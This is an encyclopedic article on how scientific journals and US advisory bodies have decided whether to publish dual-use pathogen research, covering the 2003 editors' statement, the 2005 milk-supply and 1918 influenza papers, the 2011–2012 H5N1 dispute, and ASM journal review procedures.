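# Scientific journal editors' policies on publishing dual-use pathogen research

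## The 2003 editors' statement and what it commits journals to

Some research on dangerous pathogens could help people spread disease as well as prevent it, so journals that receive such research have to decide whether to publish it. The best-known rule for that decision is the Journal Editors and Authors Group's short *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (January 2003), which editors of *Nature*, *Science* and other leading journals signed with scientists and officials.

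By the time an editor receives a manuscript, the experiments are over, and the authors have often described them to colleagues or presented early results at a conference. Publishing the paper in full lets other laboratories check the finding and use it to develop vaccines, drugs or tests, but it also gives the method to anyone who reads the journal. The editor could redact specific details or reject the paper, but then outsiders cannot properly verify the work. Editors also have no figure for the risk. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) points out that people can name the outcome they want to avoid without knowing how probable it is.

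Biologists call research dual-use when it has a beneficial purpose but someone could also use its results to do harm. Physicists had earlier used the term for work with both civilian and military applications. The biological sense covers almost all of the life sciences, so it is useless for sorting manuscripts. In 2005 the US government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an advisory body with no authority over journals. The board defined a much smaller category, dual-use research of concern (DURC), as dual-use research that "can be reasonably anticipated" to provide knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to cause serious, widespread harm.

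The phrase "reasonably anticipated" is difficult to apply because an editor has to forecast what a stranger with bad intentions could do with a result. Imperiale and Casadevall, who both sat on the board for its first nine years, judged the clause too subjective for most scientists, reviewers and editors to apply in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (2018). They thought the definition works well for excluding whole fields, such as cancer research, but badly for deciding what belongs in the category.

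US government policy does not offer a middle course either. President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) in September 1985, when officials feared that the Soviet bloc was collecting American university research for military use. A National Academy of Sciences study had concluded in 1982 that open scientific communication contributed little to the leakage. The directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), keeps the products of fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the funding agency must classify the research, and should decide whether to do so before it awards the grant. Agencies may not otherwise restrict the reporting of federally funded fundamental research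 unless a statute allows it. Imperiale and Casadevall mention export control law as the exception, and describe all other research under the policy as either open or classified.

The directive binds only federal agencies, so journal editors can still cut material from an unclassified paper or refuse to publish it. But officials can generally only request that a detail be left out of such a paper.

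### How the statement came about

The worry about published biology began shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Early that year, researchers in Australia trying to develop a contraceptive for rodents reported that they had made a mousepox virus lethal even to vaccinated mice. Some readers feared that the approach might also work with smallpox. That autumn someone posted anthrax spores to members of Congress and the media, killing several people. Two more papers followed in 2002. In one, Eckard Wimmer and his colleagues at Stony Brook described synthesising poliovirus chemically. In the other, Ariella Rosengard's group at the University of Pennsylvania compared a smallpox virus protein with its counterpart in the vaccine virus.

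Scientists also feared what Congress might do. Rappert (2014) recalls in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* that commentators warned biologists to start discussing controls themselves or have draconian ones imposed on them. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 told agencies to safeguard information that was "sensitive but unclassified", and scientists feared that officials would apply this to basic research. That would have created a category between classified and unrestricted research, which NSDD-189 leaves out. The Congressional Research Service (2003) found no consensus on what to do instead. Some wanted to rely on classification alone. Others preferred scrutiny by publishers, compulsory review by the funding agencies, or self-regulation modelled on the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists had agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering.

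The National Academy of Sciences held an open one-day workshop in Washington on 9 January 2003, at the urging of the American Society for Microbiology (ASM). A smaller group met separately the next day, and the statement records some of what they agreed. Philip Campbell, then editor-in-chief of *Nature*, attended. In *Dual-use results and scientific journals*, a set of slides for the NSABB's first meeting, Campbell (2005) wrote that the participants included people from the FBI, the CIA and the Department of Homeland Security. He reported that they wanted scientists to address the problem themselves and were not yet asking for tighter restrictions, but that "potential action by Congress loomed large." The group made the statement public in mid-February, at a scientific meeting in Denver.

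### The preamble and the four points

The statement's central claim is in its preamble. Nearly everyone in the group, though evidently not everyone, held that some information carries too great a risk of use by terrorists to be published, even though "we cannot now capture it with lists or definitions". They also acknowledged there that open publication helps public health and the fight against terrorism. An editor who adopts the statement therefore accepts that some findings should not be published, but the statement does not define which ones.

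The first point concerns scientific quality. Journals must publish work "in sufficient detail to permit reproducibility", because neither medicine nor biodefence can advance without independent verification. This commits journals not to redact casually, since a paper missing its key method does not meet the standard. The signatories did not say what an editor should do when the detail needed to reproduce a result also makes it dangerous.

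Under the second point, editors promise to deal "responsibly and effectively" with safety and security issues in the papers they receive, and to get better at spotting them. The promise is vague because it does not specify which features of a manuscript raise a security issue or what expertise a journal needs to notice them.

Under the third point, journals and scientists should consider what kind of review such papers need, and may use as models the procedures of journals that already receive many of them, of which the ASM's were the obvious example. Signatories whose journals had no process committed to setting one up in good time and to telling readers and authors about it. An outsider could at least check whether a journal had kept that promise. The statement leaves the design of the review entirely open, including whether anyone with a security background should see the manuscript.

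The other points lead up to the fourth, in which the signatories recognised that "on occasion an editor may conclude that the potential harm of publication outweighs" its potential benefits to society, and that the paper should then "be modified, or not be published". They knew that rejecting a paper would not by itself keep a finding from spreading, because scientists also communicate through seminars, meetings and electronic posting. They therefore asked journals and societies to encourage authors to use those channels in ways that keep the risk of misuse low.

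The wording of the fourth point makes publication the default. An editor withholds a paper only after concluding that harm outweighs benefit, which the signatories expected to happen "on occasion". Authors do not have to show that their work will do more good than harm. If harm and benefit look equal, or the editor cannot tell which is greater, the condition for withholding is not met and the paper goes ahead. Editors are likely to be unsure in most cases, because so little is known about the probability of misuse. The early record fits this reading. Campbell told the NSABB in June 2005 that the *Nature* journals had sent several papers out for a dual-use assessment and that none of these assessments had changed a decision. He believed the same was true of *Science*, but noted that this still had to be checked.

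The fourth point also lacks most features of a legal rule. It sets no threshold of harm and gives no guidance on how to treat a small chance of a very large disaster. It leaves the decision to "an editor" and names nobody whom the editor must consult or who could overrule the result. A journal that ignores the whole statement faces no penalty. The text also does not specify whether anyone should get details an editor removes through controlled access, meaning release only to approved people who show a legitimate need.

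In 2017 the National Academies committee found that there were still no agreed guidelines for deciding when a journal should modify or refuse a paper. A more recent paper, *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, recommends consulting publishers, funders and security agencies to develop criteria for redacting or delaying methodological details.

### Who signed

Thirty-two individuals, rather than journals, signed the statement. Only half are listed with a current editor's post, even counting a deputy and a managing editor. These editors included Campbell of *Nature*, Donald Kennedy of *Science* and Nicholas Cozzarelli of the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Reporters and scholars often describe all the signatories as journal editors, as Park did in her report from Denver, *New standards for publication of sensitive research*.

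The other signatories included Rachel Levinson of the White House science office, Elizabeth George of the Department of Energy's nuclear security agency, a librarian from the American Library Association, a fellow of a Washington security think tank, and several university scientists. Wimmer and Rosengard, who had each published one of the contested papers, also signed, and so helped set the rule for papers like theirs. They knew better than most what such work involves, but they also had an interest in keeping it publishable. Wimmer was frank about the motive, telling the *New York Times* that officials had warned the group that the government might misunderstand their work and "put the screws on".

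The statement was less international than its publicity suggested. Ronald Atlas, the ASM's president, told reporters in Denver that the group's action was international, but two years later Campbell asked on one of his slides how international the agreement was and answered "Not very".

### PNAS's policy and Falkow's objection

PNAS also had its own policy to accompany the statement. Its editors flagged submissions on diseases and pathogens that could pose a risk to public health, and the editorial board then reviewed those papers further. *Scientific publishers consider censoring "dangerous" research*, Hagmann's news report in the World Health Organization's *Bulletin*, gives the first results. In about two months the editors flagged 20 papers, less than 1% of submissions, and the board decided to publish all of them unaltered. Cozzarelli thought that any work useful to terrorists would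 also be useful in countering them. Taken literally, his view means the statement's fourth point would apply to very few papers. By Campbell's count, PNAS had handled more than 100 papers involving the US government's highest-priority bioterror agents by mid-2005, and the milk paper described below was the first that it refused, delayed or changed.

In a 2005 article, Brian Gorman complained that PNAS had given up on uniform procedures because it was pleased with its improvised handling of Rosengard's smallpox paper. He noted that nobody from the national security community had seen that paper during review. A dairy industry lawyer quotes Gorman's article at length in the National Academies' *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply*.

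Stanley Falkow, a microbiologist at Stanford, was the sharpest early critic of the statement itself. In a letter to *Science*, he argued that editors needed a definition of what they were supposed to withhold. He told the *New York Times* he doubted that a definition would be enough: "I've studied these things for 50 years, and I couldn't make that judgement." He said journals should judge scientific quality and leave alone decisions that were more political than scientific. Somebody could in principle write the usable guidelines that the statement lacks, but they would not answer his objection that editors are the wrong people to decide.

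The signatories had an answer to Falkow's first objection. Atlas called the statement "work in progress" and said the community still had to define what information would make a dangerous "cookbook". In 2005 Campbell gave a different and, on its face, better answer. *Nature* deliberately gave its security advisers no checklist, because a checklist would miss risks that nobody had foreseen. It instead asked them an open question, whether publication might be undesirable on security grounds. That is a fair reason not to bind reviewers to a list, but without one authors cannot tell in advance what will get them into trouble. The open question also leaves Falkow's second objection unanswered, because advisers still have to make the judgement he thought impossible. Campbell himself told the NSABB that without guidelines, officials tend to be too cautious, which limits access to the literature.

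### Two tests in 2005

PNAS accepted a paper by Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford that used a mathematical model to study a terrorist attack on the US milk supply with botulinum toxin and the measures that might limit the damage. After the referees had approved it and reporters had received proofs under embargo, Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), wrote to object. He argued that the paper could be a "road map for terrorists".

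HHS had an earlier chance to object. Wein told CBS News that he had sent the paper to an HHS official who asked to see it, and that he took the silence that followed to mean there was no problem. Campbell's slides also record HHS's version, that it had advised against publication. Either way, no warning reached the journal before it accepted the paper.

PNAS held the paper back for four weeks while representatives of the journal and the Academy met government officials, according to The Scientist's *PNAS publishes bioterror paper after all*. The Academy's governing council, rather than the editor, then decided to publish the article as originally accepted, and it came out on 28 June 2005. In an accompanying editorial, quoted at length in Reason's *Bioterrorism*, the Academy's president, Bruce Alberts, argued that anyone could already find everything in the paper that a terrorist could use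 with a simple web search. He added that improvements to defences, such as a faster test for the toxin, might come from scientists nobody would have thought to consult, and that a government that relied on secret analyses by contractors could badly misjudge the danger. Simonson's spokesman said that he respected the decision but disagreed with it.

Critics soon found faults in the model, which Alberts could count in his favour, since he had predicted public challenges to its conclusions. Clay Detlefsen, the International Dairy Foods Association lawyer who quoted Gorman, drew the opposite conclusion. He thought that Wein had misjudged how well pasteurisation protects milk, and that journals should not print material that could give copycats ideas. But he conceded that the studies that would have corrected Wein were not publicly available, which somewhat supports Alberts's position.

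The second test came that autumn, when *Science* was considering a paper on reconstructing the influenza virus that killed some 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. This time the security question came up during peer review. *Science* consulted the heads of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases and the Office of Biotechnology Activities, who all thought the benefits far outweighed the risks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*. At the last minute, Michael Leavitt, the secretary of HHS, insisted that the new NSABB also examine the work.

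The NSABB unanimously endorsed publishing both this paper and a companion in *Nature*. In *Unmasking the 1918 Influenza Virus*, Fauci and Gerberding (2005) gave the official reasons: the techniques were not new, and the findings could help scientists recognise dangerous changes in the H5N1 bird flu then spreading in Asia. The two directors, whose agencies *Science* had consulted, weighed "certain benefits" against "theoretical risks". Their wording is more confident than that of the 2003 statement, which describes both the harm and the benefits as only "potential". The board also suggested changes to the text of the *Science* paper, but *Science* printed it without them.

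Phillip Sharp, a Nobel laureate at MIT, wrote in the same issue that the number of agencies involved in the decision should reassure the public. Kennedy soon undercut him in a follow-up editorial, maintaining that *Science* could and would have published the paper whatever the board decided, because under NSDD-189 unclassified research should be published. He was broadly right about what the government could forbid, but his account of an editor's duty was incomplete, since two years earlier he had signed the statement asking editors to weigh harm against benefit in unclassified papers. Paul Keim, a member of the board, later said in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* that he wished the members had had more time with the 1918 work, and that he had "some regrets" because of the effect the decision would have had on policy.

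## How Science and Nature handled the H5N1 papers, 2011–2012

The hardest test of the 2003 statement came in autumn 2011, with two papers on the H5N1 bird flu virus. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had submitted one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin had submitted the other to *Nature*. Both groups had modified the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study how flu might spread among people. H5N1 rarely infects humans, but about 60% of the people known to have caught it had died. Until then, nobody was sure that it could spread easily between mammals.

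Such a result could help governments prepare for a pandemic, but someone might also use it to start one. Fouchier had already described his work at a conference in September, so the main finding was public before any editor had made a decision. The peer reviewers, the journals and the US government all recognised the dual-use problem, and the government asked the NSABB for advice.

### The board's request

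The board asked *Science* verbally on 30 November 2011, and in writing the next day, to delete details of the methods and the specific mutations, according to the announcement on Bionity, *U.S. National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommends Science to publish*. *Should the new flu stay secret?* (Zimmer, 2011) reprints the board's full recommendations, which covered both papers. The board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone replicate the experiments, and that the authors add text on the aims of the research, its possible benefits to public health and the safety measures taken. HHS agreed, passed the advice on as non-binding, and made it public on 20 December.

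The board was unanimous, and it had never before asked anyone to withhold results. Its members explained their decision in both journals on 31 January 2012 (reproduced in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza*, 2013). They wrote that the potential harm was "of unusually high magnitude" and exceeded the benefits of full publication. This judgment met the 2003 statement's condition for withholding a paper. The members did not estimate how likely misuse was, and acknowledged that such an estimate would depend on the intentions and abilities of people who wished to do harm.

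Paul Keim, who chaired the board, did not expect the details to stay secret. He told CIDRAP News (*US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*, 2011) that the details of nuclear bombs had got out too, and that he hoped to give vaccine and drug developers a head start. He called the recommendation a request to postpone publication rather than censorship. The board also worried that full publication might prompt more laboratories to work with the viruses, and that one of them might accidentally let a virus escape.

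### What the editors asked for in return

Bruce Alberts, editor-in-chief of *Science* and a former Academy president, supported the board's work but worried about keeping information from flu researchers who needed it to protect the public. He wrote that *Science*'s response would depend heavily on whether the government produced "a written, transparent plan" for giving the omitted details to every responsible scientist who requested them for legitimate health work.

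Alberts cited the 2003 statement in support. That statement had left open a conflict between reproducibility and withholding, which his access plan would have eased by letting specialists check the work while the public saw a redacted paper. He rejected the word "censorship". California Healthline's *Government Panel Asks Journals To Omit Details of Avian Flu Research* quotes his remark to the *New York Times* that the scientific community was trying "to step out front and be responsible".

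Philip Campbell at *Nature* took much the same position. He recognised the motive behind the recommendations but considered it essential for public health that researchers could see the full details of any analysis of flu viruses. He was discussing how to arrange this within the board's scheme. *Nature* had not yet accepted Kawaoka's paper, partly because it was waiting for the board. Both journals later prepared full and redacted versions of their papers.

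Albert Osterhaus, a member of Fouchier's team, said the group had "grudgingly agreed" to revise its manuscript. Vincent Racaniello, a virologist at Columbia University, thought they should have refused. He told Zimmer that a scientific paper exists so that others can repeat the work, and that the best experiments often come from unknown scientists with a fresh view of a problem. The second argument also counts against the access plan, because officials vetting applicants would probably approve established flu laboratories and overlook such newcomers.

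### The search for a way to share the details

No agency had a controlled-access scheme ready. Anthony Fauci of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded both studies, said the government was working on one. Keim said distributing the details was "not our job", according to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*. This frustrated John Steinbruner, a security expert at the University of Maryland. About five years earlier, he and his colleagues had studied a similar scenario and concluded that the government would need a system for giving such information to a limited set of vetted users. He said they had told the board this, to no effect.

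The people with the strongest claim to the details were often outside the United States. Fouchier and Osterhaus (2012), in *The fight over flu*, pointed out that most human deaths from H5N1 had occurred in Asia and the Middle East, and objected that the whole research community seemed to be following one country's advice. Any American scheme would have required deciding which foreign laboratories to trust, and both American and Dutch export rules were obstacles to sending them the information. As Kenneth Berns, a member of the board, later wrote in *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2014), no authority "able and willing to decide on distribution" existed, because one of the laboratories was Dutch and one of the journals was international.

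On 20 January the authors and other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, to give governments and organisations time for discussion. The journals also held the papers back.

### The Geneva meeting

The World Health Organization (WHO) invited 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012. They included the researchers and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating, and the journals sent editors or their deputies. The participants read both versions of each paper under tight security, so they were unusually well placed to judge whether redaction would work.

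The group concluded that redacting these two papers and giving the full details only to approved applicants would not work. The methods were already in wide use, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what the editors had removed. Nobody could say who would approve applicants, by what criteria, or how dozens of scattered recipients would keep the details confidential, and the group thought the public health need was too urgent to wait for answers. The first reason is less decisive than it looks, because if specialists can easily fill the gaps, redaction would hinder a skilled flu laboratory as little as a skilled attacker. The second reason concerned timing, and the participants accepted that the world might need an access system in future.

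The WHO group preferred that the papers be published in full after a campaign to explain the research to the public and a review of safety and security. The group was hardly neutral, because WHO had chosen people who were directly involved in the work or knew about it, and had asked them for practical solutions rather than a debate on the wider issues.

Alberts backed the outcome the same day. He said *Science* and *Nature* had been on course to print partial versions in March, but officials had met "all kinds of difficulties" in trying to get the missing details to the right people and had given up. He also told reporters that "the supreme court of decision-making on these things should not be me" and that he hoped for an international version of the NSABB (AFP, *US journal editor backs change to bird flu policy*, 2012). Like Falkow in 2003, Alberts was asking for someone other than an editor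 to make the decision.

On 22 February 2012, *Nature*'s editors called for publishing the H5N1 papers in full after a safety review, although the NSABB's advice to redact them was still in force. They judged the biosecurity objections "too general and hypothetical to justify obstructing publication and further research". They argued that flu viruses already circulating in birds had some of the changes described in the papers, so the health risk of withholding the work seemed greater than the security risk of publishing it (editorial summarised in CIDRAP News, *Nature calls for publishing full H5N1 studies, pending safety review*, 2012).

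### Why the board reversed itself

The US government reconvened the NSABB in closed session on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. The members voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. As conditions of the second vote, the board's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) required Fouchier to make several scientific clarifications and leave out any additional information that would help someone construct a highly pathogenic virus that could spread through the air between mammals.

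The manuscripts had changed, though less than one might infer from the votes. Fouchier's revision clarified how lethal his virus was. Alberts announced on 30 March that ferrets infected through the air had not died, although early reports had described the virus as both deadly and easily transmissible. Animals died only after researchers gave them extremely high doses directly, according to CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012). This mattered to the majority, who concluded that neither paper seemed to describe a virus that was both highly pathogenic and airborne.

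Kawaoka's revisions mostly expanded his discussion of benefits and safety. *Nature*'s editors later wrote that the essential science in his paper was the same at both of the board's reviews. The board also knew before its March review that his virus was not highly pathogenic. When the journals printed the board's explanation in January, *Nature* ran an interview in which Keim explained why the board wanted the paper redacted despite this, as Asia Research News noted at the time in *The NSABB explains its recommendations for influenza papers*. The board therefore went from unanimously recommending redaction to unanimously recommending publication of a paper whose findings had barely changed, so most of the explanation must lie elsewhere.

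A classified security briefing and unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in the field helped persuade most members of the U.S. National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity that knowing the mutations could improve surveillance. Members also worried that other countries would see the United States as hiding useful health information and would cooperate less on flu.

The board's options had also changed. *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* (Maher, 2012) reported that officials had found the access scheme too difficult and had in effect ruled out redaction, so members had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. In *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* (Butler and Ledford, 2012), Richard Ebright, a biodefence expert at Rutgers who thought the government should never have funded the research,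 called the reversal practical. He said that "information that's not born classified can't be reborn as classified," that much of the information was already public, and that the rest would probably leak.

The board also described its test differently. In January the members had asked whether harm exceeded benefit. In March they favoured unrestricted publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant, near-term risk, or the risk was too grave for any benefit to justify. The March test made it harder to argue for withholding a paper. A new US policy, issued the day before the vote, may have made the members more comfortable with this test, because it required federal agencies to look for such risks in research on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins long before a manuscript existed.

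### The six dissenters

The six members who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper drew the opposite conclusion about the danger from the same data. They thought his modified viruses appeared as pathogenic as the original strain, and that the paper could enable misuse in the near term. They also doubted the promised benefits, because viruses in nature might evolve along other paths and existing surveillance was too weak to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread. They had accepted Kawaoka's paper because his group had worked with less virulent strains.

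One of the six, Michael Osterholm of the University of Minnesota, criticised the meeting itself in a letter to the NIH that leaked in April. He wrote that the agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", though he did not allege a sinister motive. He objected that the technical experts did the same kind of research as the authors and had a stake in the result, and that nobody from frontline surveillance had spoken. He considered the security briefing close to useless, partly because it left out the risk of careless researchers repeating the work in unsafe laboratories. He also warned that Fouchier had told the board of another unpublished result, so the board had only "kicked the can down the road". Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who had also voted no, said his points were valid, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1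 decision* (2012). Osterholm directs the research centre that publishes CIDRAP News.

Amy Patterson, the NIH's associate director for science policy, rejected the charge, replying that Osterholm had misunderstood some of the facts and had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance (CIDRAP News, *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*, 2012). But the NIH had funded both studies and its staff had planned the meeting, so Osterholm's call for disinterested experts was reasonable regardless of anyone's intentions.

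The editors answered the dissenters only indirectly. Alberts addressed the danger by promising that the published paper would state clearly that airborne infection had not killed the ferrets. In *Introduction to Special Issue*, Alberts (2012) argued that open publication would motivate more scientists and policymakers to work on preventing a pandemic, and might produce ideas "from unsuspected sources". He had defended the milk paper in 2005 on similar grounds. Open publication could plausibly bring these benefits in the long term, but the dissenters had questioned whether they would come soon enough to justify the near-term risk.

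### The Dutch export licence

Three weeks after the vote, the NIH's director and the secretary of HHS endorsed full publication of both papers. That settled the matter in the United States, but *Science* still could not publish Fouchier's paper, because Dutch ministers had said in March that he needed an export permit to send detailed information about the virus outside the European Union. One minister thought the government could block publication by refusing the permit, a power the NSABB had not claimed.

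Fouchier at first said he would submit the revised paper without a permit. An official told *Nature* that this could bring up to six years in prison, according to KFF Health News' *Dutch Government Rule Export Permit Required To Publish Controversial Bird Flu Study*. He then applied under protest. Officials discussed the research with scientists and security experts in The Hague on 23 April, and the government granted the licence four days later, citing the NSABB's revised advice and the American decision to follow it, as CIDRAP News' *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012) reported.

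Erasmus Medical Center went to court over the requirement to obtain an export permit before publishing its research. In September 2013 a Dutch court ruled that the permit had been necessary, according to DutchNews' *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit* (2013). An appeal court later annulled that ruling on procedural grounds, according to The Trench's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*, so the annulment did not settle whether a government may require a permit for a scientific paper.

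### What the two journals printed

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May 2012, along with an editorial, a commentary by two flu researchers at the University of Hong Kong, and a risk assessment that the journal had commissioned from a biodefence agency outside the United States. The agency's anonymous assessor had "no doubt" that an exceptionally competent laboratory could use the information as the basis for a programme to develop a pandemic strain. However, the assessor found no evidence that Kawaoka's virus would be fully pathogenic in humans, and concluded that the benefits of publishing outweighed the risks.

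*Science* sent Fouchier's revised paper for further peer review and consulted his laboratory and the Dutch government. The journal published it online, free to read, on 21 June and in a special issue dated 22 June. The issue also carried a second study, which Fouchier and Kawaoka co-authored, on how likely such a virus was to evolve in nature. Fauci and the NIH's director, Francis Collins, contributed an article on lessons from the affair, and other writers covered laboratory safety, the new US policy and what biology might learn from computer security.

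Alberts relied mainly on the NSABB for security advice, and he concluded from the affair that the board needed strengthening. Nature, under Campbell, also worked with the board, but it sought a separate opinion from abroad and was more willing to state its own view, as it did in its February editorial.

*Science* and *Nature* differed most sharply over redaction. *Nature*'s editors announced in May that they would consider neither redacted papers nor restricted access "in the foreseeable future", according to CIDRAP News' *Report details changes that may boost H5N1 spread in mammals* (2012). They argued that removing key results or methods from a paper disables peer review and later research. They could not imagine a sensible criterion for choosing who should see the removed material, and they did not believe that university laboratories would keep it confidential for long. Seven weeks later,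 Alberts, the editor of *Science*, wrote that he still wanted an international system for giving withheld information to those who needed it. The NSABB wanted one too, and its six dissenters had joined the majority in calling for it.

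## How journals review a manuscript for security risks

A government board examined the H5N1 papers before they were published, but with almost every other manuscript, the journal itself has to notice a possible danger and decide what to do. The journals of the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) have one of the best-documented procedures for this.

### From submission to committee

The first warning can come from the authors. *Science* and PNAS ask them to identify their own work as possible dual use research of concern (DURC), according to *Editors Must Be Aware of Dual-Use Research* (2011), a Science Editor article by PNAS managing editor Daniel Salsbury. A declaration takes little effort, but it depends on authors recognising the problem. According to the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), Michael Imperiale, a virologist who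 sat on the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), told a workshop that he had never heard of the Biological Weapons Convention until he joined the board. He thought most biologists were in the same position.

The ASM also uses software to search each manuscript for worrying words and phrases, including the names of select agents, the pathogens and toxins whose possession US law restricts (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, *Biorisk Management Case Study*, 2023). The search is quick, but it cannot distinguish a paper on treating anthrax from one on making anthrax more dangerous. It may also miss a dangerous result with an unlisted pathogen.

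An editor uses a set of questions to check a manuscript for security risks. The American Society for Microbiology's *Editor Checklist*, last updated in July 2022, has eight. One is whether the work focuses on a select agent. The other seven are about results: whether the experiments made a pathogen more virulent; made it more transmissible or stable; made it resistant to a useful drug; enabled it to evade the immune response; changed which hosts it infects; made a host population more susceptible; or recreated an eradicated or extinct agent.

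These seven questions closely follow the effects listed in the US government's 2012 policy on DURC. That policy covered only 15 named pathogens and toxins, but the ASM's editors ask about any pathogen. A "yes" only flags a paper for a closer look, since microbiologists routinely study drug resistance for good reasons. Referees can also flag a paper. By 2011 the ASM's review forms had checkboxes for security concerns, and ticking one alerted the editor.

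The editor-in-chief then examines the flagged manuscript and may refer it to the Responsible Publications Committee, which the ASM set up after the H5N1 dispute. Gordon and colleagues report that the committee includes current and former members of the NSABB. The society can therefore get experienced advice without asking the government, as *Science* had to do in 2005 and 2011. Few journals have such advisers. Imperiale told the 2025 workshop that most people who review papers for security "don't know, really, what the concerns are".

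In a 2023 letter to the White House, *ASM Responds to White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) offered its process to other publishers as a model. It also criticised oversight based on lists, because lists are static and encourage "box-checking", but its own procedure begins with a list of agents and checkboxes. That is defensible as long as people make the actual judgement, but they may never see a manuscript that neither the software nor the questions flag.

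### The possible outcomes, and the ASM's record

Salsbury's article lists four options for an editor who has finished a security review: publish the paper as it is, publish it with a commentary that puts the work in context, remove harmful details, or reject it. In practice, editors also ask for revisions that remove nothing.

Two accounts of that record seem to conflict. In 2023 Gordon and colleagues reported that the ASM journals had never rejected or redacted a manuscript over dual-use concerns, though they had published some with editorials. In 2025 Imperiale told the National Academies workshop that the ASM had rejected no papers on these grounds but had asked authors for changes.

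Both can be true, because editors can ask for changes without asking for cuts. Imperiale and Casadevall wrote in 2018 that editors who receive papers on enhancing viruses have almost always published them in full, usually after asking the authors for more detail about their safety and security measures. Such revisions make a paper longer. This is the most likely explanation, or the ASM may have asked for its first redaction after 2023. The line between ordinary revision and redaction is also unclear. Berns recalled, without naming the journals, that editors had on several occasions persuaded authors "to redact or modify certain details". If an author drops a detail during peer review, the published paper has no visible gap, and the journal might not count the change as a redaction.

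The record also comes from ASM itself. An ASM employee helped prepare the 2023 case study, and Imperiale has long worked with ASM's journals.

### Who decides at other publishers, and by what test

Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, sets out its rule in *Dual Use Research of Concern* (DURC). The policy covers biological, chemical and nuclear threats. Authors should disclose whether regulations treat their study as possible DURC and, if so, name the authority that approved it and give the reference number. The publisher and its editors make the decision. They may take expert advice and send a manuscript to referees specifically to assess the risk of misuse.

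Springer Nature's policy words the test in two ways. The first says the benefit of publishing sensitive information "must outweigh any risks", while the second says the publisher declines a paper when the risk of misuse outweighs any potential benefit. If an editor judges the risk and benefit to be equal, the first wording requires refusal and the second allows publication. The 2003 statement has only the second, more permissive wording. Springer Nature does not expect the difference to matter often, because it expects risks to outweigh benefits "only very rarely". It also reserves the right to correct, retract or remove a paper after publication, although readers may already have copied it by then.

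*Science* and PNAS had simpler arrangements when Salsbury described them in 2011. Both told authors that the journal might consult security experts. Both chief editors had signed the 2003 statement and so accepted its test. At PNAS, however, the Academy's council took over the final decision from the editor in the dispute about the milk paper.

In 2018 *PLOS ONE* published one of the most contested papers since the H5N1 studies. Researchers had synthesised horsepox, a relative of smallpox that scientists believed to be extinct in nature, and critics feared that someone could recreate smallpox in the same way. The journal's committee on dual-use research had considered the manuscript and favoured publication. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* (Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2021) lists the case with the 1918 influenza and H5N1 papers as controversies that ended with the decision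 to publish.

Horsepox shows why reviewers cannot rely on lists of pathogens. The 15 agents in the 2012 US policy (reprinted in full in Holtcamp 2012, *One Study, Two Paths*) include both forms of the smallpox virus but not horsepox. The policy's clause on recreating extinct agents applied only to agents on the list. The ASM's version of the question has no such limit and would have flagged the paper. But people were worried about what the paper implied about a different virus, and only someone with the right knowledge could recognize that. A committee is more likely than a single editor's office to include such a person, though the decision still stays inside the journal.

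### What happens after a refusal

At an international meeting in 2008, an editor reported that her journal had rejected two manuscripts on security grounds, one about smallpox and one about anthrax attacks. The smallpox paper's author would not change it to her satisfaction and published it elsewhere. Nightingale recalled the case in *Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals* (2015) to correct the impression that no editor had ever refused a paper on security grounds.

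Editors have never agreed on how to prevent a paper rejected over security risks from being published elsewhere. At a meeting of journal editors and US officials that the NSABB convened in January 2011, many editors thought it unwise to contact an author's institution unless they suspected fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. They left editors to decide case by case whether to warn another journal that a rejected paper might be on its way, according to Science Editor. An editor who rejects a paper might therefore do nothing beyond returning it.

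Authors can also make a paper public before any journal reviews it by posting it as a preprint. The main preprint servers in this field are bioRxiv for biology and medRxiv for medicine. In 2017 *Preprinting Microbiology* called on servers to screen for dual-use research of concern (DURC), as microbiology journals already did. Musunuri and colleagues later warned that nobody can redact a preprint once it is public, so its authors have to take more responsibility for checking it beforehand.

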